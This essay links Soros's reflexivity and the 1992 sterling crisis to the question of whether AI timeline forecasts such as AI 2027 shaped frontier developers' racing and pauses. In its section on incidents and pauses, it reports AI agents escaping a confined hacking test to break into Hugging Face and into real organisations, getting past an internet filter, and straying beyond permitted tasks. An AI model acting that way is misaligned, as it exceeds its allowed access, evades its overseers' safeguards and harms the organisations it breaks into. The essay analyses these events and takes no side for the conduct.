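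The process also can't last. To keep raising earnings per share by 50% a year, the conglomerate has to buy businesses that earn $20 million, then $40 million, then $80 million. In the tenth year it would need to buy more than $5 billion of annual earnings, about three times what General Motors earned in 1968.

Soros (2009) argues in his lecture *Financial Markets* that every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. Here the trend was rising earnings per share, and the misconception was that this growth had nothing to do with issuing overpriced shares. Few people notice such a trend at first. Then investors recognise it, and their buying speeds it up. If the trend survives a setback, people become more convinced and prices move further ahead of what earnings can support. During the "twilight period" that follows, people have doubts but keep buying. Finally the trend turns,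 and prices fall faster than they rose because lenders force investors who have borrowed to sell.

Soros dates the turn in this case to the failed attempt by Leasco, a computer-leasing company, to take over Chemical Bank in 1969. (In his lecture, he mistakenly names the bank as Manufacturers Hanover.) The president of another conglomerate told Soros afterwards that he himself had "no audience to play to".

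The theory works well here because it is easy to see how the share price affects earnings. It should apply wherever companies finance growth with highly valued shares, which is why people also apply it to spending on AI. Soros proposes a different mechanism for currencies. A falling currency makes imports more expensive, which raises inflation. The higher inflation then justifies the fall and encourages traders to sell more.

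### Sixteen September 1992

Members of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) promised to keep their currencies within fixed limits against one another. Britain joined in October 1990 at a central rate of 2.95 German marks to the pound, with a floor of about 2.78. At the floor, the Bank of England had to buy every pound offered.

That promise soon required Britain to keep interest rates high during a recession. The German government was spending heavily on reunification, and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, kept rates high to hold down inflation. If Britain cut its rates well below Germany's, investors would move their money into marks. The Bank of England therefore kept its main interest rate at 10%, even though unemployment was close to 10%.

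In early September 1992 the British government arranged to borrow about $14 billion in foreign currency to defend the pound. Italy devalued the lira on the 13th. On the evening of the 15th, when the pound was already close to its floor, news agencies reported remarks by the Bundesbank's president, Helmut Schlesinger, that seemed to allow for further devaluations.

The next morning the Bank bought pounds on a huge scale. At 11 o'clock it raised its interest rate to 12%, and early in the afternoon it announced 15% for the following day. The pound stayed at the floor. That evening the chancellor, Norman Lamont, suspended Britain's membership. The 15% rate never took effect, and the rate went back to 10%.

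It isn't surprising that the rate increases failed. Someone who kept money in pounds for a week at 15% instead of 10% earned about 0.1% more. With even a one in ten chance of a 10% devaluation that week, the expected loss from devaluation was 1%. Sweden, which wasn't in the ERM but had a similar commitment, raised its overnight rate to 500% on the same day, the equivalent of almost 10% a week. This preserved the krona's fixed rate only until November.

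Soros's fund bet against the pound by borrowing pounds and selling them for marks, expecting to repay the loans later with cheaper pounds. Soros told The Times in October that the fund's position had totaled almost $10 billion, and that it had meant to sell about $15 billion. If the pound had held, the fund would have lost little more than the difference between British and German interest rates. By the end of September the pound had fallen to around 2.50 marks, about 10% below the floor. On a position of that size, this fits the usual estimate of his profit, $1 billion or slightly more.

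Treasury papers released in 2005 put the government's loss at £3.3 billion. Only about £0.8 billion of this came from buying pounds and selling them for less. Most of the rest was the £2.4 billion that the papers estimated the Treasury would have gained if it had still held $24 billion of foreign currency when the pound fell.

### Three models of an attack

In Paul Krugman's 1979 model, a government fixes its exchange rate while printing money to pay for a deficit. People exchange the surplus money for foreign currency, which drains the government's reserves. Suppose reserves are $20 billion and fall by $1 billion a month. They would run out after 20 months, and the currency would then drop suddenly. But traders who foresee the drop will sell before it, just as shareholders would sell the bank shares that everyone knows will fall next Friday.

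The attack comes when the remaining reserves equal the amount of currency people will no longer want once its value starts to fall. If that amount is $6 billion, traders buy the last $6 billion of reserves all at once in month 14. The attack is sudden, but the government's policy alone caused it, and a good economist could have calculated the date in advance.

Maurice Obstfeld showed how belief can decide the outcome. In his example from 1996, two traders each hold 6 units of a currency, and the central bank has enough reserves to buy 10. Selling costs a trader 1. If the reserves run out, foreign currency becomes 50% more expensive. The table shows each trader's profit, with the first trader's listed first:

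| | Second trader holds | Second trader sells |
|---|---|---|
| First trader holds | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| First trader sells | −1, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

A trader who sells alone can't exhaust the reserves and loses the 1 unit she spent on trading. If both sell, each exchanges 5 units, gains 2.5 and keeps 1.5 after costs. Like the depositors in Merton's bank run, each should therefore sell if she expects the other to sell, and hold otherwise. Fundamentals still matter, because no attack could succeed with reserves of 20, and either trader could succeed alone with reserves of 6.

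Obstfeld also replaced the fixed stock of reserves with a government that weighs the harm done by defending its currency. If people expect a devaluation, interest rates must rise to keep them from selling the currency. High rates deepen a recession and make the government more likely to give up, so the expectation can again cause the devaluation.

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998 that this range of possible outcomes can depend on traders all knowing exactly the same thing. In a simplified version of their model, $\theta$ is the share of traders who have to sell for the attack to succeed, and each trader has a slightly different estimate of it. Consider a trader who is just undecided. She can't tell whether most of the others have higher or lower estimates than hers, so she regards every possible share of sellers as equally likely. The chance that enough of them sell is then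 $1 - \theta$. With a gain of 2.5 and a cost of 1, as in Obstfeld's example, she is indifferent when

$$2.5\,(1 - \theta^*) = 1, \qquad \theta^* = 0.6$$

So the currency falls if fewer than 60% of traders are needed to bring it down, and otherwise it survives. Traders' beliefs still drive the attack, but the fundamentals now determine those beliefs. In this model, higher interest rates can defend the currency. If they raise the cost of selling to 2, $\theta^*$ drops to 0.2, and the currency falls only if fewer than 20% of traders are needed.

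### Which model fits

Krugman's model, taken literally, fits Britain's case badly. Britain wasn't printing money to pay for a deficit, and inflation was falling. Traders in the model would anticipate a crisis, but Andrew Rose and Lars Svensson found in 1994 that interest rates showed little sign of an expected ERM crisis until late August 1992. Krugman was right, though, that a fixed exchange rate can fail because it conflicts with the government's other policies. After leaving the ERM, Britain cut its interest rate to 6% by January 1993, which suggests that 10% had been much too high for its economy.

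What happened in Britain was much closer to Obstfeld's model, in which a government can defend its currency but may decide that doing so would hurt the economy too much. Many British mortgages had variable rates, so homeowners would have felt a 15% interest rate almost at once. It is harder to show that sterling fell only because traders expected it to. We would have to know that Britain could have stayed in the ERM if nobody had attacked the pound, and German rates came down so slowly over the following year that it may have had to leave anyway. France is a better example of a self-fulfilling attack. It had low inflation, yet the franc came under such heavy attack in 1993 that the ERM's members had to widen their limits to 15% on either side. By the end of that year the franc was close to its old rate again, which suggests that its fundamentals had not required a devaluation.

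Morris and Shin's model adds a reason for the timing. Traders who had doubted the pound for months needed to know whether others would sell too, and Italy's devaluation and Schlesinger's remarks gave them public evidence. Later work showed that very precise public information can bring back Obstfeld's multiple outcomes, because everybody then knows what everybody else has heard. A single episode can't confirm the model, though, since nobody recorded the traders' private estimates. Most plausibly, German interest rates and the British recession made the pound vulnerable, and traders' beliefs about one another brought it down that Wednesday instead of months later or perhaps not at all.

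Soros blamed German reunification for upsetting a system that had been near equilibrium for about a decade. His part in the fall is hard to measure. His $10 billion position was large compared with the reserves. In 2004 Giancarlo Corsetti, Amil Dasgupta, Morris and Shin showed that one big trader can make smaller ones more willing to sell, especially if they can see what he is doing. But many banks and companies were selling too, and most of them had enough reason to sell without him. His forecast also became public only afterwards. Schlesinger's remarks came closer to a self-fulfilling public prediction, although the pound was already in trouble when traders read them.

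Sterling did not follow the path Soros describes for currencies, in which a falling exchange rate leads to higher inflation and further falls. British inflation, excluding mortgage interest, fell from about 4.7% in 1992 to 3% in 1993, probably because unemployment was high. The sale of pounds was reflexive in the general sense, since traders' beliefs changed the government's policy, but the episode supports Obstfeld's theory at least as well as Soros's.

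### The super-bubble

Soros interprets the 2008 crisis as the end of a "super-bubble" that had been growing since the early 1980s. In his account, the trend was the increasing use of credit, and the misconception was that markets correct themselves and governments should leave them alone. Banking crises in 1982 and later, the 1987 crash and the collapse of internet shares in 2000 each tested this misconception. Each time, governments rescued the financial system, but people wrongly concluded that markets had recovered without help, and they then borrowed even more.

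This resembles the argument that the calm of the Great Moderation encouraged borrowing, except that here rescues encouraged it. That part is plausible, since a lender who expects a rescue has less to fear. But Soros admits that his model can't predict whether the bubble will survive the next crisis. He wrongly thought the emerging-market crisis of 1997–98 was the end of it. In 2008 he got the direction of markets right, yet price swings repeatedly forced him to reduce his positions at the wrong time. The theory could be right and a trader using it could still lose money, because it is a weak guide to timing.

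### The debate of 2013

The crisis made academics more willing to discuss the theory. INET Oxford, a research institute, reports that the *Journal of Economic Methodology* published a new essay by Soros in 2013, after its editors had invited 18 scholars to respond. Workshops at the Central European University, which Soros founded, supported the project, so the contributors were perhaps a friendlier group than average, though several of them disagreed with him.

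The philosopher Francesco Guala (2013), in *Reflexivity and equilibria*, argued that standard theory already covers reflexivity. Models with several equilibria can describe feedback loops, and so can models of informational cascades, in which people copy others because they assume the others know something. He thought the real problem was that neither traders nor theorists have enough information to identify the equilibria and the tipping points between them. Obstfeld's table supports Guala, because it contains a self-fulfilling attack even though all its traders are rational.

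Soros's defenders answered that such models leave out fallibility. Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, accepted that rational expectations allows beliefs and events to influence each other. He objected that it assumes people more or less know the correct model of the economy, when they actually have to work one out from limited data while everyone else is revising theirs. Frydman and Goldberg (2013), in *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, blamed economists for assuming away the kind of uncertainty Frank Knight described, in which people can't assign probabilities. They proposed "imperfect knowledge economics", which allows for such uncertainty in mathematical models that economists can still test against data.

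Davis (2013), in *Soros's Reflexivity Concept in a Complex World*, added that models of herding cover only half of the theory. The traders in these models learn from others but have fixed preferences, whereas a crash may change a real trader's attitude to risk. He also argued that trading keeps changing what prices measure, so price movements may follow a Cauchy distribution, whose extremes are so large that it has no defined average or variance. This goes too far, because although share prices make more extreme movements than the Black–Scholes formula assumes, most studies don't find enough of them to leave the variance undefined.

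A more damaging complaint is that no outcome could contradict the theory. Convergence between views and reality counts as negative feedback, divergence counts as positive feedback, and a bubble that stops early counts as one cut short by negative feedback. Soros says his theory can be tested by comparing it with the efficient-market hypothesis, but he admits that both are pseudo-scientific by the standards of his teacher Karl Popper, who held that it must be possible to prove a scientific theory false. His evidence is his trading record. Cross, Hutchinson and colleagues (2013), in *Reflections on Soros*, point out that a trader always tests several assumptions together, so when a trade loses money, he can't tell which of them was wrong. Similarly, a profit doesn't show which of them were right. Soros's $1 billion profit shows that he judged the pound correctly, but many people did so without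 his philosophy.

Beinhocker replied that a theory can be scientific without forecasting anything. Darwin couldn't say which species would evolve next, but he predicted that very old rocks would contain fossils, and scientists eventually found them. Similarly, Soros's theory predicts that bubbles go through particular phases. But Soros says that the length and strength of these phases are unpredictable, and that real booms rarely follow his model exactly. This weakens Beinhocker's answer, because it is hard to say what record of prices would count against the theory.

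Laboratory experiments offer a stricter test of the underlying idea. Cars Hommes, who discusses them in *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria* (2013), and his colleagues had paid small groups of people to forecast a price that depended on the group's own average forecast, $\bar{p}$. Apart from small random shocks, the price followed one of two rules:

$$p = \tfrac{20}{21}\,(\bar{p} + 3) \qquad\text{or}\qquad p = \tfrac{20}{21}\,(123 - \bar{p})$$

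Both rules have a fixed point of 60. If everyone forecasts 70, the first rule gives a price of 69.5, so they are nearly right and have little reason to change their forecasts. The second rule gives 50.5, so the error is large and they quickly learn to forecast something else. In the experiments, groups under the second rule soon settled near 60, while most groups under the first drifted slowly above and below it for a long time. These results support a testable version of Soros's claim and contradict rational expectations, which predicts 60 under both rules.

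Soros partly agrees with critics who say that he is "merely stating the obvious", but argues that his propositions deserve attention because economists have ignored something so commonsensical. That is too strong, since Morgenstern worried about the problem in 1928, and by 1996 Obstfeld had modelled traders who bring down a currency because they expect it to fall. It is fairer to say that economists studied reflexivity mainly among people who forecast well, and paid less attention to errors that last because they almost come true.

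## Published AI timelines and what developers did

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Whether it comes true depends largely on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. People at those companies read such forecasts closely. A company that expects its rivals to build a very powerful system by 2027 may hurry to get there first, much as a trader sells a currency because she expects others to sell. Or it may become alarmed and slow down.

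### What AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about the near future. In it, an invented American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. In January 2027 they improve three times as fast, and in February Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model.

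In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Even so, the company's algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding is only part of research. By the end of the year AI is better than people at every task. The story has two endings. In one, the race with China continues and AI wipes out humanity, while in the other OpenBrain slows down and humanity survives.

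*AI 2027* was named for the year its authors thought the single most likely for an explosion in AI ability. Their medians, the years by which they thought the odds were even, were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028, and his colleagues' ran into the early 2030s. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile. Many readers missed this, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the website to correct them.

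### Where the date came from

The forecast of a superhuman coder relied on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do software tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, which it calls the model's time horizon. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that.

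One of the authors' methods extended this trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. They started from 15 minutes at 80% reliability and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time, and about the same to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the faster curve, $n$ doublings take

$$t_n = 4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^n}{0.1} \text{ months}$$

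The forecasters disagreed about how long the horizon had to be. One thought tasks of a month and a half would be enough, which is about 10 doublings from 15 minutes of work. Eli Lifland thought it would take tasks of ten years, or about 16 doublings.

| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

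The choice of curve mattered more than the disagreement about the horizon. On the faster curve, requiring a horizon 80 times as long delays the superhuman coder by only eight months, because the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value. Even a model that could handle only 15 nanoseconds of work in 2025 would reach ten-year tasks before 2029. The authors had reasons for expecting doublings to get faster. For example, a person who can manage a one-month project doesn't need many new skills for a two-month one. But those reasons don't support this curve over the many others on which doublings also get faster.

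The full model also allowed for AI speeding up research before the superhuman coder arrived, which brought the date forward further. A revision in July 2025, made after outside criticism, moved the model's median about a year and a half later. This shift came from the model's mathematics, three months after publication, before readers could have had much effect on AI research.

The outside forecasters who had worked on the project also expected later dates. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) argued that experiments take weeks or months no matter how fast the coders are. They doubted that companies would devote most of their resources to internal research when they could sell products, and they thought governments might intervene.

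### The charge that the scenario hastens the race

Saffron Huang of Anthropic argued that *AI 2027* made frightening outcomes more likely by making them look unavoidable and burying the points at which people could act. In 2026, a guest on The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* similarly said that such scenarios "hyperstition" the AI race, or talk it into existence.

The mechanism is plausible because a race rewards people for doing what they expect others to do. The scenario's effect may also depend on how much of it people believe. Someone who believes all of it, including the ending in which everyone dies, has a strong reason to slow down. But an official who believes only that powerful AI is coming in 2027 and that China is close behind has a reason to speed up.

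*AI 2027* says on its website that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that it aims for accuracy. Kokotajlo and his co-authors added the more hopeful ending after finishing the first, and offered prizes for rival scenarios. Kokotajlo told Sun, in *daniel kokotaljo*, that the story was his best guess and that he hadn't written it to prove that everyone will die, though he conceded that it has that effect. These statements address the forecasters' motives, but a forecaster who cares only about accuracy can still start a race, just as an honest economist can cause a wheat shortage.

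Their better defence is that the race was already under way. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each predicted human-level AI within about five years, and Washington had seen new technology as a contest with China for a decade. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which they published in 2026, describes what they want to happen. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent runaway growth in AI ability, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Kokotajlo discussed it with Lawfare as a way to test a policy by working out in detail how it might go.

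### Who read it and what they did

By the project's own count, almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. The podcasters Rodriguez and Cox say that millions have read the scenario. Its best-known reader is Vice President J. D. Vance. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo (Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Soon afterwards, in an exchange reprinted by the newsletter Faster, Please!, Vance told Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Vance said he was worried about AI, but when Douthat asked whether the government could pause it if it got out of control, he said he didn't know, and wondered whether China would pause too.

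Some readers have called this a failure, because the vice president came away thinking about China. Others were impressed that he would discuss a pause at all. Neither group knows what he would have said without the scenario, and he had spoken about competition with China long before it appeared.

AI Futures Project also ran a four-hour exercise in which players act as companies and governments, starting in April 2027. Its *About Us* page lists researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the participants, along with congressional staff and journalists. So people who could act on the forecast heard it, but there is far less evidence about what they did afterwards.

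In the table, "documented" means that the person concerned said so publicly or that a record shows it. "Claimed" means that only an interested party says so, and "conjectured" means that the step is plausible but there is little evidence for it except timing.

| Step | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A senior official read the scenario | Vance said so | Documented |
| Staff at AI companies and in Congress acted it out | The organisers say so | Claimed |
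| It changed how participants thought about AI | The organisers say many found it helpful | Claimed |
| It made officials keener to race China | Vance's answer, which fits his earlier views | Conjectured |
| It led a company to speed up | Critics' arguments | Conjectured |
| It led a company to slow down | Pauses more than a year later, after other events | Conjectured |

One part of the scenario counts against the charge that it was causing the race it described. In the scenario, China's government takes control of the country's AI research in mid-2026 and pours resources into catching up. Its authors admitted in August 2026 that this apparently hadn't happened.

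Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024, is a stronger candidate for a forecast that encourages racing, because it openly urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, extrapolated from past growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, and concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of a researcher by 2027. He expected the American government to take charge of AI development. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. Its members could easily have read the essays and may have been influenced by them, but this is conjecture, because the commission routinely advises Congress to compete with China. Aschenbrenner himself started an investment fund based on his forecast.

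### Dates that companies set for themselves

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) notes that he also said the company might fail completely at this goal. The date is both a forecast and an instruction to his staff, who will receive the money and computers to meet it.

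OpenAI could also meet a deadline it had kept secret, so success would make the date a self-fulfilling prediction only if announcing it contributed, for example by attracting engineers, reassuring suppliers or making rivals bring their own plans forward. Altman had also set September 2026 as the date for an "automated research intern". That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had one by its own measurements, although more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human help. A success is weak evidence of forecasting skill when the same company chooses the date, does the work and judges the result.

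Anthropic was less cautious, telling the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields. *AI 2027* came out a month later, so the company wasn't responding to the published scenario. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of Anthropic's forecast coming true at about 6%. He proposed counting it as wrong if, by July 2027, AI clearly couldn't do almost all AI research work without people.

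He also recalled a shorter-term forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest. Greenblatt thought this hadn't come true. By late 2026, Anthropic was saying its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its own systems. Amodei seems to have been right about the direction but at least a year too early, and it is hard to see how readers of the forecast could have caused the delay.

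The chip industry is the best example of companies turning a forecast into a schedule. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he revised the forecast, now known as Moore's law, to a doubling every two years. A chip maker can't move to smaller components until other firms have developed the machines, chemicals and design software. Each of these firms loses money if it is ready years before the rest, and customers if it is late. From the 1990s the industry used Moore's law to publish shared roadmaps of what everyone would need and when. Firms kept to the pace partly because they expected the others to.

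But physics limited what the industry could achieve by following a schedule. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to run at about 10 gigahertz by 2011. Heat prevented this, and most still ran below 4 gigahertz that year. Intel also fell behind the two-year schedule of Moore's law in the 2010s, even though everybody in the industry still knew the law.

AI timelines have coordinated companies much less than the chip industry's roadmap did. A lens maker could learn from the roadmap which lens to have ready, but *AI 2027* doesn't specify what anyone should build next. The forecast date has also moved too much to serve as a schedule. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's software engineers was late 2029, and by April he had brought it forward to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The regular growth in computing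 power, which developers, chip makers and data-centre builders all plan for, is a closer match to Moore's law.

### Warnings, incidents and pauses

Warnings could also have slowed the work. In July 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for slower development. According to The Cognitive Revolution, more than 1,100 people from AI companies signed it. That month, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

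In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. The first of Amodei's two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), by a political scientist, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leader does have less to lose than its rivals if everybody slows down, but that doesn't make the warning false.

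The companies made several pauses in these months:

| 2026 | What the company did | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack, and tests that could not rule out critical hacking ability |
| August | Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks | The break-ins at three organisations |
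| September | OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got past an internet filter; agents had also probed government websites |
| September | OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its permitted tasks in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks | Faster progress and the prospect of AI that builds its own successors |

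Incidents or test results came before every pause except the last. Forecasts may still have influenced how managers reacted to those incidents and results. At a company where nobody had thought about losing control of AI, a break-in might have led to a software patch and an apology. OpenAI's managers had spent years hearing that such incidents could be early signs of something worse. I think this probably mattered, but that is a conjecture about what people would otherwise have done.

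Anthropic's decision to move the start of a model's training from November to January is the clearest case of a company slowing down because of what it expected. The company wanted to improve security and make the model's behaviour more reliable. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. In a passage quoted by La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he said that no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to safety and security, and barred the use of each new frontier model in research on future models for 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

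He was acting on his own company's forecast, and his first essay had appeared two months earlier, so the delay can't be attributed to any one published timeline. The delay also affects Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. The company's own caution may be the reason if it misses that date by a few weeks, but the delay would explain almost none of an error of years.

Other developers carried on. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 at about the time of its share sale, before it paused further frontier releases. The Random Archivist's *2027* reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI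 builds better AI. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps that small, a delay at one company may do little except let another take the lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi argues more harshly that Anthropic draws others into the race by trying to lead it responsibly.

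### Did the trend move?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. The best model scored about 126 in March 2023, 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. A later estimate puts growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The increase between August 2025 and September 2026 works out to about 16 points a year.

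The acceleration therefore began before *Situational Awareness* and a year before *AI 2027*. Growth stayed about the same after both were published, so the index shows no sign that either sped up AI progress. They could still have had an effect, because progress might have slowed without them as easy improvements ran out.

The index is also too coarse to detect the pauses. At 15 points a year, a two-week pause would hold the index back by about 0.6 points and a six-week pause by about 1.7, even if every company stopped at once. One model's score differs by 0.4 points between two editions of Epoch's tables.

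METR's time horizons are even less useful for 2026. METR's January figures implied a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, while later estimates by others were closer to four months. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, so they might not show whether the trend sped up or slowed down in the summer of 2026.

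Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026, when they had more data. If the forecast led companies to move faster, the effect was too small to make the forecast accurate.

METR then studied progress inside Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the autumn METR estimated the company was advancing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up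 that large by November below 4%.

This can be consistent with the steady index, which covers publicly available models and ends in September, while METR was looking at recent work inside one company. The estimate might also be too high, since the range is wide and the 80% is a guess. If the estimate is right, the acceleration could have happened even if nobody had read a forecast, because AI tools were helping researchers work faster, which is the mechanism the scenario described.

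Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Extending recent progress in research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending staff estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their main model gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate. They called for an industry-wide pause in the same post. Nine days later, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of the military news site Defense One that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

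In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thought the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat below 50%. He also wondered why people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Readers probably discount a company's claims about its own speed because those claims help it recruit and raise money.

### Forecasting as if nobody slows down

The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The forecasters had adopted a similar condition in August 2026, after realising that they had never agreed on what they were forecasting. Their documents implied that they allowed for government action, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none. They decided to forecast what would happen if work went as fast as technically feasible, because they thought this more informative than guessing how much governments and companies would slow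 it.

This is a conditional forecast, like the epidemic forecast that assumes no social distancing. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 60% if nobody slows down and 10% if companies and governments do. If the chance of a slowdown is $s$, the overall chance is

$$0.6\,(1 - s) + 0.1\,s$$

With $s$ at 20%, the overall chance is 50%. If the forecast alarms enough people to raise $s$ to 60%, that chance falls to 30%. The published figure is 60% in both cases, so a successful warning doesn't make it wrong.

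The condition leaves out what may be the largest uncertainty for anyone who has to plan, so a minister preparing for mass unemployment still needs an estimate of $s$. The original scenario had a similar gap. Schwarz and colleagues said in 2025 that it left out early government intervention for the sake of the story, although such intervention might matter more than anything else.

If a company slows down because of a conditional forecast, the condition no longer holds and the forecast doesn't count as wrong. But if a company speeds up because of it, the condition still holds, and the forecast may come true partly through its own influence. Anyone who later scores the forecast could mistake that influence for accuracy.

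The wording will matter when someone checks the result. A company that uses its computers to serve customers instead of running experiments isn't going as fast as technically feasible, but few people would call that a deliberate slowdown. It is also unclear whether a six-week delay at Anthropic is "substantial". The forecasters could settle this in advance by stating how far each kind of delay would move their date. A six-week delay at one company should excuse a forecast for being at most about six weeks early, and less if a rival was ahead.

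## The AI investment boom

Investors also read forecasts of AI, and they pay for much of the computing power that developers use to train models. A forecast could therefore help make itself true in five steps:

1. People who believe the forecast expect AI to earn more revenue.
2. Investors supply more capital to AI companies.
3. The companies buy more chips and electricity.
4. Developers use the extra computing power to train better models.
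5. People see the better models and conclude that the forecast was right.

If the fourth step fails, the forecast raises share prices for a while and does little for AI.

### Capital and computing power

OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). In February 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. By November, investors were more cautious. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports, also from unnamed sources, that OpenAI cut its next round from at least $30 billion to $15–20 billion.

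Most of the spending goes on chips and data centres. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts planned capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion for 2026. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. These totals overlap because OpenAI will rent much of its computing from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

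More computing does improve models, but with diminishing returns. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text, $L$, falls with the computing used to train it, $C$, roughly as

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times as much computing cuts a language model's error in predicting text by 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes a hundred times the original amount. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that extra computing had produced 60–95% of the improvement in language models over roughly the previous decade, and better algorithms the rest. That estimate is also based on how well models predict text, so it may not apply to the later training that made recent models good at programming. Diminishing returns could explain why Epoch's index of AI ability rose steadily while spending soared.

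The fifth step depends partly on customers. OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September, then stalled when users were less impressed by GPT-6.2, according to the people who spoke to the Journal. A disappointing model can therefore reverse the loop.

### Suppliers who finance their customers

Some of the capital comes from companies that sell chips and computing to the developers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and a $7 billion profit, although it has $3 billion less cash. The profit is real only if its shares in the developer keep their value. Someone who looked only at the sales would think demand for chips had grown by $10 billion.

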